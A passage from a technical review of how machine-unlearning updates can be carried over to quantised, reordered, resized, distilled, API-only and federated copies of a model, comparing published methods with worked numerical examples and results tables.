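Removing the adapter leaves $W - B^*A^*$, which is not the original model. Attaching $BA$ alone to a descendant would also be wrong, because the descendant still contains $B^*A^*$. The provider would have to publish the difference $BA - B^*A^*$, which fits in an adapter of twice the rank.

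*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents UUE, an adapter designed to detach cleanly. UUE inserts a square matrix after the feed-forward part of several middle layers and leaves the original weights alone. The matrix starts as the identity, which passes its input through unchanged, and unlearning adds a change $E$ to it. Removing the matrix restores the original computation exactly.

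UUE computes $E$ in four steps:

1. Record the feed-forward outputs on the forget set, $H_F$, and on the retain set.
2. Find the directions in which the retain outputs are small, and build the projection $N$ onto them.
3. For each forget output, search for a small shift that makes the original answer more likely. Call the shifted outputs $A_F$.
4. Choose the $E$ that moves the forget outputs towards the opposite points, $-A_F$, while using only the directions in $N$.

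The last step minimises

$$\lVert (I + E)H_F + A_F \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } E = EN,$$

which has an exact solution. In the main setting, the projection guarantees that the total disturbance to the retain outputs is at most a tenth of the size of $E$. It also limits forgetting, since UUE can't change any part of a forget output that lies in directions the retain set uses heavily. As with K-FADE, the protection covers only the provider's retain set on the base model.

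UUE produced modest forgetting. With Llama-2-7B and only two TOFU authors to forget, its forget quality was 0.027, so the test could still distinguish the resulting model from the retrained one. With ten authors, forget quality fell to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.5% to 37.0%, and MMLU from 60.8% to 48.7%. K-FADE produced more forgetting and lowered MMLU by only about a point, although the UUE evaluation concentrated on subjects close to the hazardous ones, where larger losses are normal.

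A low-rank version, UUE-L, performed about as well on Zephyr-7B (35.8% on biology and 49.3% on MMLU). Going by the model's dimensions, UUE-L needs about 1.8 million parameters across seven layers, compared with 117 million for the full version.

An adapter placed after a layer also changes a descendant differently than a fixed update does. Ignoring any bias terms, if the layer's last weight matrix is $W$, UUE turns it into $(I + E)W$, so the change to the base model is $EW$. On a descendant with weights $W + \tau$, the adapter makes a change of $E(W + \tau)$. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, let $W = 2$, $E = -0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, so the descendant's weight is 3. Attaching the adapter gives 1.5, whereas adding the base model's change, −1, gives 2. Han and Takahashi's safety patch works like the second calculation, since they computed it from the base weights and then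 fixed it. Nobody has tested which approach works better for forgetting.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses ordinary LoRA adapters of rank 8 or 16 on all the large matrices. Each training round takes three steps to repair performance on the retain set, then one small forgetting step. The forgetting step makes the model less certain about each token in the forget set, but stops once the model's uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1,400. A penalty grows whenever performance on the retain set falls below a chosen level, and shrinks only slowly afterwards.

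LoRA helped here, contrary to the early LoKU results. The score for retained knowledge of the Harry Potter books was 0.66 with adapters, but 0.31 when the researchers applied the same procedure to all the weights of Llama-2-7B. The full fine-tune was a single run with no other design changes, so it might have done better with its own settings. The two papers also used different losses, and their results don't establish whether low rank makes unlearning safer in general.

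BLADE suppresses more than the retrain standard calls for. When a small Llama model had to forget 20 TOFU authors, the results were:

| Model | Probability of the forgotten answer | Word overlap with the forgotten answer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| BLADE | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.593 |

A model never trained on the authors would predict some of the words, but BLADE avoids nearly all of them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also report that BLADE's forgetting weakens when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the original forget data.

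The experiments with LoKU, UUE and BLADE show that an adapter can hold an unlearning update for a language model. Each adapter was attached only to the model it was made for, so the experiments don't show whether it would work on a fine-tuned descendant.

### Keeping the adapter separate

If the company's update damages the hospital's chatbot, or the company deleted the wrong person's data, the hospital can undo the change by removing the adapter file. It can also swap in an improved adapter later. If the adapter had been merged, the hospital would have to subtract $BA$, and rounding might prevent it from recovering the original weights exactly.

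Rounding is another reason not to merge the adapter into the model's weights, because it can erase small changes. A separate adapter preserves more of them because it stores its small numbers on their own and adds its correction to the layer's output.

Separate files make doses easier to count as well. A holder can see which adapters a model has and avoid applying one twice.

Combining many adapters has limits, however. The outputs of LoRA adapters add up, but so do their ranks. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 128 adapters of rank 16 take up as much space as the matrix itself. Side effects also accumulate. When SPM erased one, two and three characters, the change in images of Pikachu, which was not a target, was 18.6, 26.7 and 33.2, respectively. These changes were still smaller than the 72.2 that ESD produced after erasing one character.

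### Merging it permanently

A detachable adapter leaves the original weights intact, and they still contain the information about the person. Anyone who has the files can load the model without the adapter and ask about that person. This takes no data or training, whereas relearning requires some fine-tuning.

Someone could also leave out the adapter by accident. They might download only the main weights file of the hospital's model, fine-tune it and publish the result. Neither their model nor its descendants would have the adapter. If the update had been merged into the weights, they would have copied it too, although their fine-tuning could still weaken it.

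Merging also avoids extra computation each time the model runs. Lyu and colleagues estimate that attaching 20 erasers increases the time per image from 3 seconds to 6. But their gate depends on the prompt, so merging removes it. In the Mickey Mouse test, 35.1% of images were matched to the substitute without the gate, compared with 13.5% with it, and images of dogs changed more than twice as much.

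Merging can be undone if the company has published the adapter. Anyone with the merged weights can then subtract the adapter and recover the hospital's old model, apart from rounding errors. Merging therefore protects mainly against accidental removal and against people who don't have the adapter.

Whether to merge the adapter or keep it separate depends on who has access to the weights. If patients use the hospital's chatbot only through a website, they can't detach the adapter, so a separate one suppresses the information about as well as a merged one. If the hospital publishes its model, it should merge the adapter first and withdraw the old version. It may want to keep a private copy of the old weights in case the update causes problems, but that copy would still contain the information the person wanted deleted.

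## What can be done where the weights no longer match?

Suppose the hospital wants its chatbot to run on cheaper computers. It might round the weights to fewer possible values, remove parts of the network, or train a smaller network to imitate the chatbot. The company's update may not fit the new model, which lacks some of the base model's weights or stores them too coarsely to represent the change.

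The simplest solution is usually for the hospital to add $u$ to the full-size chatbot and then repeat the rounding, cutting or imitation. This is impossible if the full-size model is lost or belongs to someone else. It also doesn't help with models that never had the base model's weights, such as a new version the company trained from scratch on much the same data.

### Quantised copies

In its simplest form, quantisation replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

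$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}(w/\Delta).$$

If weights are quantised in steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 0.15, because 0.137/0.05 is 2.74, which rounds to 3. If the unlearning update lowers the weight to 0.127, the stored value is still 0.15, because 2.54 also rounds to 3. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, state the general condition that rounding cancels a change exactly when the old and new weights round to the same multiple of the step. If rounding cancels most of the changes, the quantised model may behave much as it did before unlearning.

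Some changes survive rounding but come out too large. Lowering a weight from 0.130 to 0.120 moves the stored value from 0.15 to 0.10, five times the intended change. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding levels, a change of 0.01 crosses a boundary for one weight in five. The average change is still 0.01, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. For a change of 0.001, the standard deviation is about seven times the change, so rounding most distorts updates made of many tiny changes.

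Adding $u$ directly to the quantised copy is worse. Its weights already lie on the rounding levels, so a weight of 0.15 reduced by 0.01 becomes 0.14 and rounds back to 0.15. Rounding erases every change smaller than half a step. The hospital should therefore patch the full-precision parent, quantise it again, and test the quantised model, because testing the parent would not show whether rounding had undone some of the forgetting.

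Many quantised copies, including most direct children of IBM's Granite model, are made directly from the base and don't need a transferred update. Their holders could quantise the provider's unlearned base instead.

If the hospital has lost the full-precision parent of a fine-tuned copy, it could leave the quantised weights alone and attach the update as a separate adapter at higher precision, which would preserve the update's small changes. It could also convert the whole copy back to a high-precision format before adding $u$, but it would lose the memory savings of quantisation.

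A provider can also design the update to survive rounding. FOM-UL, the unlearning method of Ranjan and colleagues, concentrates the change in a few layers. It scores each layer $\ell$ by

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\ell L(S_F) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\ell L(S_R) \rVert + \varepsilon},$$

where $\nabla_\ell$ is the gradient with respect to that layer's weights and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A layer with gradient lengths of 6 on the forget set and 2 on the retain set scores about 3, while one with lengths of 4 and 4 scores about 1. FOM-UL changes only the highest-scoring layers and adds the next best if the model still reproduces too much of the forget set.

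The researchers unlearned TOFU data from Llama-3.2-1B and then quantised the model. The table shows how much of the forgotten text the quantised model still reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 10. LUNAR is a method that redirects internal activations, and SURE is an earlier method designed with quantisation in mind.

| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.80 | – | – |
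| Gradient difference | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

At 4 bits, the model unlearned with gradient difference reproduced as much as the original model did at full precision. LUNAR and FOM-UL scored almost the same before quantisation but very differently afterwards, so a provider can't choose a method from full-precision scores alone.

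At 4 bits, SURE suppressed memorised text as well as FOM-UL did, although Ranjan and colleagues describe FOM-UL as better at this than competing methods after quantisation. FOM-UL scored higher on retained data (2.04 compared with 1.80 for SURE), though quantisation had lowered its score from 2.90. It also came closer to a retrained model on a membership inference measure where 0 means a match, scoring −2.00 compared with 3.68 for SURE. The researchers claim no guarantee of erasure, and they quantised only models that had gone through unlearning directly. A transferred update would have to still work despite both the mismatch with the descendant and the rounding.

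### The same architecture with different units

A conversion tool may have reordered the hospital's hidden units. If the hospital knows the new order, it can reorder the update to match. Let $W_1$ be the weight matrix that feeds a hidden layer, $W_2$ the matrix that reads from it, and $P$ the reordering. The converted model has weights $PW_1$ and $W_2P^\top$, so the two parts of the update must become

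$$PU_1 \quad \text{and} \quad U_2P^\top.$$

For example, suppose the update changes the incoming weights of two units by −0.02 and 0.05. If the tool swapped the units, the hospital must apply the changes in the opposite order, 0.05 and −0.02.

If the order of the units is unknown, software can compare their weights and pair the most similar ones. This should be easy for a copy that someone reordered and fine-tuned lightly, because each unit would still closely resemble its original. Matching is much harder for a model trained separately from a different random start, whose units may have learned different features.

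Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tried the harder case with a method called TransFusion. It goes through one layer at a time and repeats the process until the pairings stop changing:

1. Pair the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices. These numbers don't depend on the order of the units inside a head.
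2. Pair the units inside each matched pair of heads. Keeping units within their heads preserves what the attention layer computes.
3. Pair the units of the feed-forward layers.
4. Adjust the shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that both parts of the sum have the same order.

The method uses no data or training, and a provider needs to run it only once for each pair of base models. The provider can then apply the same reordering to every later update.

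The researchers tested TransFusion by moving image-recognition skills between two separately trained CLIP models. Adding the task vectors without reordering them lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by up to 22 points. With TransFusion, which reorders them first, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5.0 points. Little of the skill carried over, since the receiving model started below 50% on all four tasks and the fine-tuned source model scored above 95% on three of them.

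GradFix, introduced in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2025), filters the update instead of reordering it. It uses a majority vote over a few labelled examples to estimate the sign of each entry of $g$, the gradient of the task loss at the receiving model. It then keeps an entry of the task vector only if it has the same sign as the matching entry of $-g$, the direction that lowers the loss. If the estimated signs are right and the step is small enough, every remaining entry either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

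Using GradFix for forgetting would mean replacing the task loss with an unlearning loss, which requires examples from the forget set. Suppose that $u$ is (−0.02, 0, 0.05) and the gradient of the unlearning loss at the receiving model is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3). Lowering that loss means lowering the first and third weights, so GradFix would keep the first entry of $u$, which is negative, and drop the third, which is positive, giving (−0.02, 0, 0).

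A holder could use the same filter on an ordinary fine-tuned descendant, but the filter ignores curvature. In the earlier two-weight example, the descendant's forget loss has no slope along the first weight, which is the only weight the update changes. GradFix would therefore drop the whole update, although adding it would raise the forget loss by 0.08.

In tests on five image tasks, GradFix raised the average accuracy of a separately trained CLIP model from 54.5% to 64.5% with one labelled example per class. Fine-tuning the same model gave 94.7%. When the researchers filtered the old task vector using the correct signs from the fine-tuned model instead of estimated ones, accuracy reached 85.7%. The old vector therefore contained much of what was useful for the new model, and most of the shortfall from fine-tuning came from not knowing which entries to keep.

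### Different widths and depths

Reordering and filtering both require weight matrices of the same shape. If the models have different widths, their layers represent text or images with lists of numbers of different lengths, so $u$ has the wrong shape.

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, translate between these representations with a method called THESEUS. They run the same inputs through both models and record the activations before and after each layer. They then find two matrices, $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$, that rotate the first model's activations to match the second's as closely as possible. If $U_A$ is the change to a layer of the first model, the change to the corresponding layer of the second is

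$$U_B = T_{\text{out}}^\top\, U_A\, T_{\text{in}}.$$

Suppose that a layer in the narrow model has two inputs and one output, and its update is (−0.02, 0.05). The wider model has three inputs. The alignment matches the narrow model's first input to the wider model's third, and its second input to the mixture (0.6, 0.8, 0). With the output unchanged, the translated update is

$$-0.02\,(0, 0, 1) + 0.05\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.03, 0.04, -0.02).$$

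It has the same length as the original update, so the translation doesn't strengthen or weaken it.

THESEUS needs no labels or gradients to align the models. When it moved eight image skills to a wider CLIP model, average accuracy rose by 5.8 points with 32 alignment images and by 10.7 with 1,600. Fine-tuning the wider model directly raised it by 31.6. These figures use the best strength found for each task, and choosing that strength requires a way to measure success.

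Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, align the output side differently. For a linear layer, each gradient descent step changes the weights by a product of two things: the layer's input $x$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to its output. With both written as row vectors, the task vector after $T$ steps is

$$\tau = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, g_t^\top x_t .$$

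Their method, BiCo, therefore aligns the inputs using activations and the outputs using gradients. With 100 calibration images and no search for the best strength, it gained 18.9 points on a similar test, just over half the 35.2 gained by fine-tuning. THESEUS gained only 3.8 points under the same conditions. BiCo also gained 12.9 of a possible 24.5 points between models with different numbers of layers, by pairing each layer with the one at the nearest relative depth.

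The formula for $\tau$, with its sign reversed, also holds for an update made by plain gradient ascent, so BiCo could in principle translate such an update. It would need the gradient of the loss on forget examples in both models. K-FADE's updates fit the formula less well because they also depend on the base model's curvature, which the receiving model may not share. Neither the BiCo paper nor the THESEUS paper tests forgetting.

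### Removing a skill from another kind of model

Park and Cho (2026) tested removal across architectures in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*. They used six families of image–text models, which score how well a photograph matches text. They measured how fine-tuning changed one model's scores, then made another model's scores change in the opposite direction, without translating weight changes.

For each pairing of $N$ images with $M$ class names, they record the similarity score before and after fine-tuning. The differences form an $N$ by $M$ table, which has the same shape for every model. If fine-tuning raised one model's score for a photograph and the words "stop sign" from 0.20 to 0.32, the table entry is 0.12. To remove the skill from another model that scores the same pair at 0.25, they would edit that model to lower the score to about 0.13.

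They tried two kinds of edit. One multiplies the model's last weight matrix $W_p$ by a correction,

$$W_p \leftarrow (I + \alpha A)W_p,$$

where a single least-squares calculation finds $A$. The other trains a low-rank adapter throughout the image encoder, which takes around ten minutes on one GPU for a pair of tasks. Both edits need unlabelled images and class names, but not the first model's weights.

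Across 240 combinations of task, source model and receiving model, the last-layer edit lowered average accuracy on the target task by 35.2 points, from 61.0% to 25.8%. It also lowered accuracy on the two control datasets, by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Using a table measured on the receiving model itself, instead of one from another model, removed about as much skill on the target task with roughly half the damage to the controls.

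Park and Cho also compared their edits with GradFix and THESEUS on different models that share an architecture. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method removed.

| Method | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| THESEUS | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| GradFix | 35.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Last-layer edit | 33.6 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Low-rank adapter | 28.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

GradFix removed the most skill but hurt performance on CIFAR-100 much more than the other methods did. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed this damage. The adapter removed less skill but had the smallest side effects overall. THESEUS barely worked, though it is mainly meant for moving updates between models of different sizes.

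These experiments removed image-classification skills, so the edited models became worse in general at classifying traffic signs or satellite photographs. A person who asks for deletion wants their own data removed, but Park and Cho did not test whether a model forgot a particular photograph. The last-layer edit also leaves the rest of the image encoder unchanged, so anything the earlier layers memorised remains.

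The method doesn't apply to a chatbot either, because it needs a model that matches text with images or sound. Someone could record how unlearning changes a language model's probabilities for different answers and train another model to reproduce those changes. This would be close to distillation, which is already used more directly in unlearning.

### Distilled students

The hospital can't add $u$ to a distilled student that started from random weights. It can instead patch its full-size chatbot and use that as the teacher, whose outputs a new student learns to imitate. For each training text, the student learns to lower

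$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{student}}\big),$$

the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next word.

Distillation may also make the forgetting harder to undo. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained randomly initialised students on the outputs of unlearned models. The students learned the teachers' visible behaviour but not the hidden knowledge that normally makes relearning quick. A teacher that only suppresses information about the person could therefore produce a student that lacks that information.

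The hospital needs a new student for this, because an old one retrained on the patched chatbot's outputs may stop outputting the information but still retain it. Lee and colleagues also trained existing models to imitate an ideal teacher, one that had never seen the unwanted data, and a little further fine-tuning still brought the unwanted abilities back.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then distils the unlearned model into that copy. More noise makes relearning harder but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation. That is still a very large amount of computation for a hospital, though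 a small student model needs less training than a full-size chatbot.

The result also depends on the teacher. In their image experiments, Park and Cho tried to remove skills by distilling from models trained to be good at those skills, and the attempt left no usable model. An unlearned teacher avoids this problem because it already behaves in the desired way. But if the hospital's teacher is a chatbot with a transferred update, the student will also imitate any knowledge the update failed to remove and any damage from interference.

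Before training a new student, the hospital should check whether the old one can answer questions about the person. A student trained only on medical conversations may never have learned those facts, unless it started from a pretrained model that was itself trained on the Wikipedia article.

### Models available only through their outputs

The hospital may rent its chatbot from a cloud company that doesn't share the weights. It then can't edit the model, but it may be able to correct the answers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, do this with two small models. The models start out identical, and unlearning changes one of them. The difference between their logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next word, becomes a correction to the large model:

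$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{small, unlearned}} - \ell_{\text{small}}).$$

Suppose the large model is completing a sentence about where the person works. It gives the right employer a logit of 5 and two wrong ones a logit of 3 each, so the right employer has a probability of 79%. If unlearning lowers the small model's logit for the right employer from 4 to 1 and changes nothing else, the correction at $\alpha = 1$ is −3. This lowers the large model's logit for the right employer to 2 and the probability of that answer to 16%.

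The size of the correction has to suit the large model. If fine-tuning had raised the right employer's logit to 7, the same correction would leave it at 4, and the answer would still have a probability of 58%. Huang and colleagues therefore train the small model on the combined output, so that its correction suits the large model. In their tests on language models, this method removed target data while largely preserving other abilities.

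A provider could use the same formula to transfer forgetting without changing any weights. It would replace the two small models with its base model and its unlearned base, and add the difference in their logits to a descendant's output. The descendant could have any architecture, as long as it used the same vocabulary. This resembles adding $u$, except that the effects add up in the outputs rather than in the weights. This proposal follows from the formula, but Huang and colleagues did not test a correction made for one model on that model's fine-tuned descendants.

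Running two extra models for every word takes a lot of computation, especially if both are as large as the base. The correction also needs logits for the whole vocabulary, so an interface that returns only the few most likely words isn't enough. Above all, the large model stays the same. The cloud company can still query it without the correction, which suppresses the information for the hospital's users but doesn't delete it from the model.

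The options differ greatly in what they ask of a holder and in how well researchers have tested them for forgetting.

| Case | Method | Data needed | Compute needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy with its parent | Patch the parent and quantise again | None beyond what the quantisation tool uses | One quantisation run | Moderate for unlearning followed by quantisation; none for transferred updates |
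| Quantised copy without its parent | Attach the update as a separate adapter | None | A little extra each time the model runs | None for this use |
| Reordered units | Reorder $u$ to match | None | Very little if the order is known, otherwise one matching run | Exact in principle for a known order; no forgetting tests |
| Same architecture, trained separately | TransFusion | None | One matching run per pair of base models | Weak: small gains when adding skills |
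| Same architecture, trained separately | GradFix | A few labelled examples, from the forget set if the aim is forgetting | Gradients for those examples | Moderate for removing image skills, with large side effects; none for records |
| Different width or depth | THESEUS or BiCo | A small set of inputs, with labels for BiCo | Forward passes, plus one backward pass for BiCo | Moderate for adding skills; almost none for removal |
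| Different image–text architecture | Platonic Task Arithmetic | Unlabelled images and class names | One calculation, or minutes of adapter training | Good for removing image skills; none for records |
| Distilled student | Distil a new student from an unlearned teacher | Training text for the student | A full distillation run | Good for ordinary unlearned teachers; none for teachers with a transferred update |
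| Outputs only | Logit offset | The forget set, for whoever trains the small model | Two extra models for every word | Moderate for suppression; none for offsets moved to descendants |

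## What does federated unlearning show about many diverged copies?

Federated learning offers a precedent for deleting data that has influenced many copies of a model. Several parties, called clients, train one model together while keeping their data to themselves. Suppose twenty hospitals do this. A central server sends each hospital the current global model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patient records and sends back the change in the copy's weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, adds the average to the global model, and starts the next round.

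If one hospital later withdraws its records, the server can't remove their influence just by excluding that hospital from future rounds. Since the second round, every other hospital has been training from a model that the departing hospital helped to shape, so their updates depend on its records too. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) call this forward coupling in *Federated Unlearning*. By the end of training, those records have influenced the global model and every local copy.

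The methods below all deal with this spread or with inherited knowledge more generally. None of them adds a finished unlearning update to a copy that someone else has fine-tuned, so these related operations provide only indirect evidence about transfer.

### Why subtraction damages the model

If the server has stored all the updates, it could subtract the departing hospital's share. An example with one weight and two hospitals shows the problem with this. The best weight is 4 for hospital A's records and 8 for hospital B's. In each round, each hospital sends an update that would move the global weight halfway to that hospital's best value, and the server adds the average of the two updates to the global weight.

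| Round | Global weight before | A's update | B's update | Global weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

By the third round, B's records have pulled the global weight past 4, so A's update turns negative. From then on, A's updates mostly counteract B's. If the server subtracts B's updates, A's counteracting updates remain with nothing to offset them. After ten rounds the global weight is 5.99, and subtracting B's share leaves −2.00. Ten rounds of training on A's records alone would have given 4.00, so the subtraction moves the model further from the correct weight.

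### Replaying the updates with corrections

Liu, Ma and colleagues' method, FedEraser, rebuilds the model from its starting weights. During the original training, the server stores every client's update at regular intervals. When a client leaves, the server discards that client's updates and replays the stored rounds with the others:

1. It sends the partly rebuilt model to the remaining clients, which train it for fewer steps than they did originally.
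2. It corrects each client's stored update $U$ using the new one, $\hat U$.
3. It averages the corrected updates, adds the result to the rebuilt model, and moves on to the next stored round.

The correction keeps the length of the stored update but takes its direction from the new one:

$$\tilde U = \lVert U \rVert\,\frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U \rVert}.$$

The first round needs no correction, because the starting weights contain nothing from the departing client. In the two-hospital example, FedEraser stores every round and ends at 3.25 instead of −2.00. It doesn't reach 4 because the stored lengths are too long for a model that has nearly converged, so the weight keeps jumping back and forth across 4.

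Liu and colleagues tested FedEraser with 20 clients, storing updates from every second round and halving the local training, which should make it four times as fast as retraining. On CIFAR-10 it took 751 seconds, compared with 3,010 for retraining. The rebuilt model classified 56.2% of new images correctly, about half a percentage point less than the retrained model. Replaying the stored updates without corrections took a fraction of a second, but accuracy was only 40.8%. Both methods used the same stored rounds, so the difference comes from the corrected update directions.

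On the departed client's own images, the retrained model scored 57.7%, FedEraser 55.6% and the uncorrected replay 33.9%. The replay's low score again reflects general damage rather than better forgetting. FedEraser also came close to retraining under a membership inference attack. The attack's F1 score fell from 0.951 on the original CIFAR-10 model to 0.629.

The method saves computation but uses more storage. With 20 clients and a model of 7 billion weights at two bytes each, every stored round would take 280 gigabytes. The remaining clients also have to train again. A later survey with the same main title, *Federated Unlearning* (2024), describes FedRecover, a method that requires less training from them. FedRecover estimates most of the new updates from the stored ones, and requests the exact update from a client when the estimate is large.

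### Subtracting and then repairing

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, let subtraction damage the model and then repair it. The server subtracts all of the departing client's past updates from the global model, then trains the damaged model to imitate the old global model's outputs. Methods of this kind use public or other outside data for the imitation, so the clients don't have to take part.

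The teacher still contains whatever the departing client contributed. But the target here is a backdoor, so if the outside data doesn't contain the trigger, the teacher behaves normally and the student has no backdoor behaviour to copy. Wu and colleagues report that the method removes backdoors completely and maintains the model's performance. Facts about a person would be harder to keep out of the teacher's answers.

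Other methods also combine a crude edit with a repair. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, describes some that negate or perturb the parameters and then restore accuracy with a brief recovery step. *FedQUIT* (2024) uses neither the stored updates nor the outside data. For each example to be forgotten, it lowers the current global model's score for the correct class and leaves the other scores unchanged. The departing client then trains its copy to reproduce the altered scores. This takes a single round but requires the forget set.

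### Overwriting with a sparse adapter

In *Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting* (2025), Zhong, Bao and colleagues leave the global model's weights unchanged and put the unlearning in an adapter. Their method, FUSED, first runs one ordinary training round and measures which layers change most across the clients. For those layers, it creates a sparse set of extra weights by randomly discarding most positions. The remaining clients then train only these extra weights on their own data, and the server averages them. This training is supposed to overwrite what the departing client contributed.

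In the main test, one of 50 clients had maliciously mislabelled its images, and the server had to remove its influence. With a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on remaining data | Accuracy on forgotten data | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.71 | 0.04 | 42.73M |
| FedEraser | 0.67 | 0.04 | 42.73M |
| FUSED | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.98M |

FUSED matched FedEraser's accuracy while sending about a fortieth of the data. It took 262 seconds, compared with 434 for retraining and 991 for FedEraser.

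A second experiment tested knowledge shared by several clients. The departing client held all the CIFAR-10 images of one class and 90% of those of another, and the other clients held the remaining 10%. Every method reduced accuracy on the first class to zero. On the shared class, accuracy was 0.38 after retraining, 0.37 with FUSED and 0.14 with FedEraser. FUSED was therefore one percentage point below retraining, although Zhong and colleagues describe it as better. It did preserve what the remaining clients had also taught the model, as the retrain standard requires.

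It is less clear how much the adapter erased. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the researchers trained the unlearned models on the forgotten data again. The FUSED model reached an accuracy of 0.97 and the retrained model 0.77, which suggests that some of the knowledge had survived in the FUSED model. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored higher, at 0.49 against 0.42 for FUSED. Removing the adapter restores the old knowledge completely, as with the detachable adapters discussed earlier. Zhong and colleagues present this as an advantage for clients that change their minds. They also acknowledge that FUSED needs a lot of remaining data and the participation of every client that holds it.

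### Copies that differ by design

With all these methods, the server can give every client the same new model. Personalised federated learning is closer to the transfer problem, because each client keeps some of its own weights. In FedPer, the clients share the layers that extract features from an image, and each trains its own final layer, which holds about 0.5% of the weights in a ResNet-18 classifier. In Ditto, each client has its own complete model, and a penalty keeps it close to the global one. A Ditto copy resembles a full fine-tune, and the penalty has the same form as the one in the earlier linear regression example.

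*pFedUL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2026) lists 18 earlier federated unlearning methods. Fifteen assume a single global model, and the other three only partly account for differences between clients. Each client has fitted its personal layers to the shared ones, so when the server removes someone's influence from the shared layers, it can disturb features that the remaining clients' personal layers depend on. This resembles the interference described in earlier sections, except that the server changes shared layers rather than a separate base.

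Their method, pFedUL, estimates how much the departing client influenced each layer, corrects the shared layers by different amounts, and discards that client's personal layers. The remaining clients then briefly retrain their own personal layers to fit the corrected shared layers. Liu and colleagues report an 8.4-fold speed-up, forgetting comparable to full retraining, and an average personalised accuracy of 97.3% for the remaining clients. The accuracy figure is probably a percentage of what those clients had before, since the tests included CIFAR-100, a difficult 100-class image dataset.

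The last step suggests that, after transfer, the hospital could freeze the weights that the company's update changed and fine-tune only some of the others on medical data. This might restore the model's performance on its task without directly reversing the update, although changes to the other weights could still counteract its effect. A Ditto client has less protection, because its personal part is the whole model.

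### Following the deletion through a family of models

*Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies the setting closest to a base model with many descendants. It represents a family of models as a graph, with an arrow from each model to those derived from it. The arrows never form a loop, and a model can have several parents. These graphs can describe federated learning, fine-tuning for new tasks, and models updated repeatedly as new data arrives.

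When a deletion request comes in, the method searches the graph for the origins, the first models that clearly recognise the unwanted data. It edits the origins and all their descendants, since the descendants may have inherited the knowledge. It makes these edits all at once, whereas an ordinary approach would work down the graph one generation at a time.

To decide which weights to change, it uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. For weight $l$, the entry is the average squared gradient of the log probability on some dataset. The method computes $\hat F_l$ at the origin on the data to be forgotten, and $F_l$ at each descendant on that descendant's own training data. If the first is much larger than the second, the weight presumably matters more for the unwanted data than for the rest. The descendant then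 shrinks it:

$$w_l \leftarrow \min\!\left(\tau\,\frac{F_l}{\hat F_l},\ \eta\right) w_l \qquad \text{if } \frac{\hat F_l}{F_l} > \gamma,$$

and leaves it alone otherwise. Here $\tau$ is a scaling constant and not the fine-tuning change. The experiments used $\tau = \gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

Suppose $\hat F_l$ is 4. A descendant with an $F_l$ of 0.2 keeps 5% of the weight, one with an $F_l$ of 2 keeps 10%, and one with an $F_l$ of 5 keeps all of it. A transferred update would change that weight by the same amount in all three. The rule is abrupt because a weight loses at least 90% of its value as soon as $\hat F_l$ exceeds $F_l$.

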